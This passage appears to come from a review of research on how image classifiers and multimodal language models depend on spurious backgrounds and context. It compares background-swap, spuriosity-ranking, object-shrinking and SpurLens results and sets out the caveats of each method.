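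A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% with a background from the same class and 76.3% with one from a random class. Only 6 of the 20 points lost between the first and last figures depend on the background's class. Without the same-class test, the whole loss could be mistaken for the effect of misleading backgrounds. The 6 points may understate that effect, because a seabird on a forest background also counts as "same class".

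The difference was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why it was larger for the second group. They also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network choose the background's class. This is a worst-case result and doesn't measure how often a network will fail.

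More recently, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied how closely the background relates to the object. They took objects and 1,137 backgrounds from ImageNet's validation pictures and used an inpainting model to fill the holes that the objects left. To measure how far apart two classes i and j are, they used the weights u that a classifier's last layer assigns to each class:

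D(i, j) = 1 − cosine of the angle between uᵢ and uⱼ

They put this distance on a common scale for ten classifiers and then averaged it. They then tested 35 networks on objects pasted onto backgrounds from nearer and more distant classes. Every network's accuracy fell with distance, by about 9 to 19 points from the nearest backgrounds to the farthest.

The result depends on the measure of distance. Distances from other networks' visual features gave the same decline in accuracy, but those from text or from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, gave different curves. The result also depends on the background. As the distance grew, accuracy mostly fell for nature scenes, but it rose for some backgrounds, more often scenes of human life.

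Bersch and colleagues also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Placing the object on a plain black, white or noise background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original picture. With only the background, six representative networks chose the right class 13.3% of the time on average, versus 0.1% for random guessing. So the networks use both object and background but depend much more on the object, which agrees with the revised noise test.

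For one transformer, ViT-B/16, they examined which classes individual image patches supported. In some pictures the model misclassified, many patches still supported the object's class. Using this patch evidence to reorder the candidate classes raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though they measured the gain on the same pictures they had used to develop the method. This fits Moayeri and colleagues' finding that transformers retain enough information about the object to classify it on a grey background. However, most of the fall in accuracy with distance came from pictures in which few patches supported the object's class.

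Swapping backgrounds in the training pictures can show where a classifier's dependence on backgrounds comes from. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds, where 240 (5%) of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the "wrong" background. Leaving out those 240 pictures lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4%. Training on the remaining pictures with automatically swapped backgrounds raised it to about 92%. All the networks had the same design, so the training pictures must account for most of the difference.

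### Pictures ranked by the strength of the spurious feature

Another test leaves the pictures unaltered. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sorted the pictures of each class by how strongly its spurious features appear. They used the robust model's units and the worker labels from Salient ImageNet, and defined the spuriosity of picture x for class c as

spuriosity(x) = average of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ over the spurious features i of class c

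Here rᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. For example, a picture of an otter in rippling water ranks high, while a picture of an otter on land ranks low. The spurious gap is a network's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation pictures of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked.

All 89 networks tested were less accurate on the low-ranked pictures, by roughly 10 to 30 points averaged over the 357 classes with a known spurious feature. These pictures answer two objections to the noise test, because they are natural photographs and come from the validation set, which the networks hadn't trained on. However, the comparison holds only the class fixed. Otters on land may also be smaller or photographed from unusual angles, and the accuracy gap would include those effects.

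Ten pictures at each end is also a small sample for a single class. If accuracy is near 50%, the difference in accuracy between two sets of ten has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Testing more networks doesn't reduce the part of this error that comes from the choice of pictures.

In 15.7% of the classes, the networks were less accurate when the spurious feature was strong. The clearest example is "car wheel", whose spurious feature is the body of the car. Average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the pictures that showed it most strongly, presumably because the networks classified them as cars instead. Such conflicts are possible for many classes, since 63.8% of the spurious features are core for some other class.

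Some of these answers are wrong only according to the label. Wang and colleagues checked the five classes with the most negative gaps against a more careful set of labels. Among the top tenth of pictures by spuriosity, 80% contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the bottom tenth. Each group had only about 25 pictures, but the difference is large.

For most classes, the spurious feature goes with higher accuracy, whereas Singla and colleagues found that it did harm more often than good. The two results are compatible because they come from different sets of pictures. Singla and colleagues looked at pictures that a network had assigned to a class, and water can lead the network to label other things as drakes. The spurious gap is measured on pictures that do belong to the class, so it reflects how water helps the network recognize actual drakes.

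Wang and colleagues proposed the ranking partly to replace the noise test. They object to the original accuracy drops because the pictures are unfamiliar, the results depend on the noise settings, and networks differ too much in their tolerance of noise for a fair comparison. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) was an imperfect attempt to deal with the last problem.

### Objects shrunk, moved or erased

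Moayeri and colleagues argued that small, off-centre objects lead models to rely on spurious features. *Corner Cases* tests this with the Hard-Spurious-ImageNet dataset. The researchers cut out each object using its bounding box, shrank it and pasted it into either the centre or the top right corner of a picture 224 pixels wide. The background came from either the object's original picture, with the object erased, or a random picture. The table shows the results for objects in the centre.

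| Network | Object width | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 112 pixels | 65.9% | 46.6% | 19.3 points |
| ResNet-50 | 56 pixels | 38.6% | 8.7% | 29.9 points |
| ResNet-50, more augmentation | 112 pixels | 72.9% | 45.1% | 27.8 points |
| ResNet-50, more augmentation | 56 pixels | 49.1% | 13.2% | 35.9 points |
| ViT-B, pre-trained with CLIP | 112 pixels | 71.3% | 46.4% | 24.9 points |
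| ViT-B, pre-trained with CLIP | 56 pixels | 44.8% | 7.2% | 37.6 points |

Small objects are hard to recognise even on their own background, but a random background makes them much harder. When the background changes, the first ResNet-50 keeps about 71% of its correct answers on large objects but only 23% on small ones. Position matters less, at least for this network, whose accuracy falls by 6 points when a small object on its own background moves to the corner. The bounding box still contains some of the original surroundings, so the true effect of the background may be larger.

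The second ResNet-50 scores 7 points higher than the first on large objects against their own background, but about 1.5 points lower when the background is random. If the two networks differ only in augmentation, this supports Singla and colleagues' conjecture that heavy augmentation can increase dependence on the surroundings. This is better evidence than the noise test could give, because networks trained with heavy augmentation may also tolerate noise better.

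The researchers also erased the objects completely and tested which classes a ConvNeXt network could still recognise. Snorkel and volleyball were among the easiest, and both belong to the 15 *Hard ImageNet* classes, for which Singla and colleagues found only spurious features. Results from two methods with different networks and masks therefore indicate that the surroundings are nearly enough to recognise these classes.

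### Language models that accept pictures

*SpurLens* extends the question to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. For each object, a detector ranks pictures by how clearly a proposed spurious feature appears. The model then answers three versions of the question "Is the object present?" for the 50 pictures ranked highest and the 50 ranked lowest. The test measures how often the model recognises an object that is there and how often it reports one that isn't (hallucination). The table gives the results for the 100 ImageNet classes used in Spurious ImageNet.

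| Model | Recognised, feature present | Recognised, feature absent | Hallucinated, feature present | Hallucinated, feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Spurious features make hallucination roughly 10 to 26 times as common. For example, a bird feeder can lead LLaVA to report a bird that isn't there. The models tested were all fairly small, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current ones.

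The differences are too large on average, because for each class the method reports only the feature with the largest effect out of up to 32 candidates. Even if a model recognised 95% of objects whatever else was in the picture, the largest of 32 independent differences would be about 9 points by chance, with 50 pictures on each side of the comparison. The researchers compared their results with a random baseline and report that the effects are statistically significant, but the smaller recognition gaps deserve caution. They also warn against using the results to rank models.

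The researchers removed the patches containing the object from *Hard ImageNet* pictures before Qwen2-VL processed them. The model still reported the object in 50.2% of the pictures with a strong spurious feature and 37.2% of those with a weak one, compared with 6.6% of completely black pictures. Removing patches makes the input unfamiliar, which may raise both of the first two rates, but it doesn't obviously explain the 13-point difference between them. Telling the model which spurious feature to watch for didn't close the recognition gap.

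None of these studies applied the noise test to a multimodal language model, so there is no direct comparison with core and spurious accuracy.

### Comparing classes and kinds of network

"Band aid" is one of the few classes with published figures from both noise tests and real photographs. Adding noise to either of two spurious features lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points. On Spurious ImageNet, the researchers' robust ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.246 for this class. This means that when a picture with a band aid was paired with one without, the model gave "band aid" a higher probability for the one without about three-quarters of the time. The networks differ, but both results suggest a strong dependence on spurious features.

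For kinds of network, the agreement is mixed.

| Comparison | Noise test | Tests without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained and ordinary ResNets | Adversarially trained ones have lower RCS | Adversarially trained ones do worse on Spurious ImageNet and in the spuriosity rankings |
| Transformers and convolutional networks | Transformers have lower RCS | No clear difference on Spurious ImageNet, and accuracy falls with background distance for both |
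| Zero-shot CLIP and other networks | CLIP has very low RCS | CLIP does unusually well in the spuriosity rankings |

The evidence that adversarially trained ResNets depend on spurious regions is fairly strong, although their lower clean accuracy probably explains part of their result. There is much less evidence that transformers do, so their low scores on the noise test are more likely due to their tolerance of noise on the object.

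The results for CLIP conflict. Wang and colleagues used each network's accuracy on high-ranked pictures to predict its accuracy on low-ranked ones, and zero-shot CLIP beat the prediction by more than any other group of networks. Their introduction describes CLIP as the most biased, but their results section and appendix show the reverse. On Waterbirds, however, Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for zero-shot CLIP. Its overall accuracy there was 60%, so it may have trouble telling waterbirds from landbirds on any background. CLIP's low RCS is therefore weak evidence that it depends unusually heavily on spurious features.

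Differences between classes are more consistent than differences between networks. In the spuriosity rankings, the gap varied about three times as much across classes as across networks, and the class gaps of pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues also greyed out, blurred or scrambled the regions of all 5,000 class-feature pairs. The resulting accuracy changes for a ResNet-50 and a small transformer had a correlation of 0.72. None of these studies compares the spurious gap with the accuracy drop from noise for each of the 357 classes, which would be a useful next step.

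Which test to use depends on the question.

| Question | Suitable test | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier use this region of the picture? | Noise on the region, with a random region as a control | The noise itself may cause errors |
| Is the spurious feature enough to trigger the class? | Spurious ImageNet | The photographs were chosen partly because they fool classifiers |
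| Does a misleading background cause errors when the object is visible? | Swapped backgrounds, with same-class backgrounds as a control | Cutting and pasting leaves flaws |
| Is accuracy lower on ordinary photographs without the feature? | Spuriosity rankings | The photographs may differ in other ways |
| Does the background matter more when the object is small or off-centre? | Hard-Spurious-ImageNet | Bounding boxes include some of the surroundings |
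| Does a multimodal language model report objects that aren't there? | *SpurLens* | It reports only the largest effect for each class |
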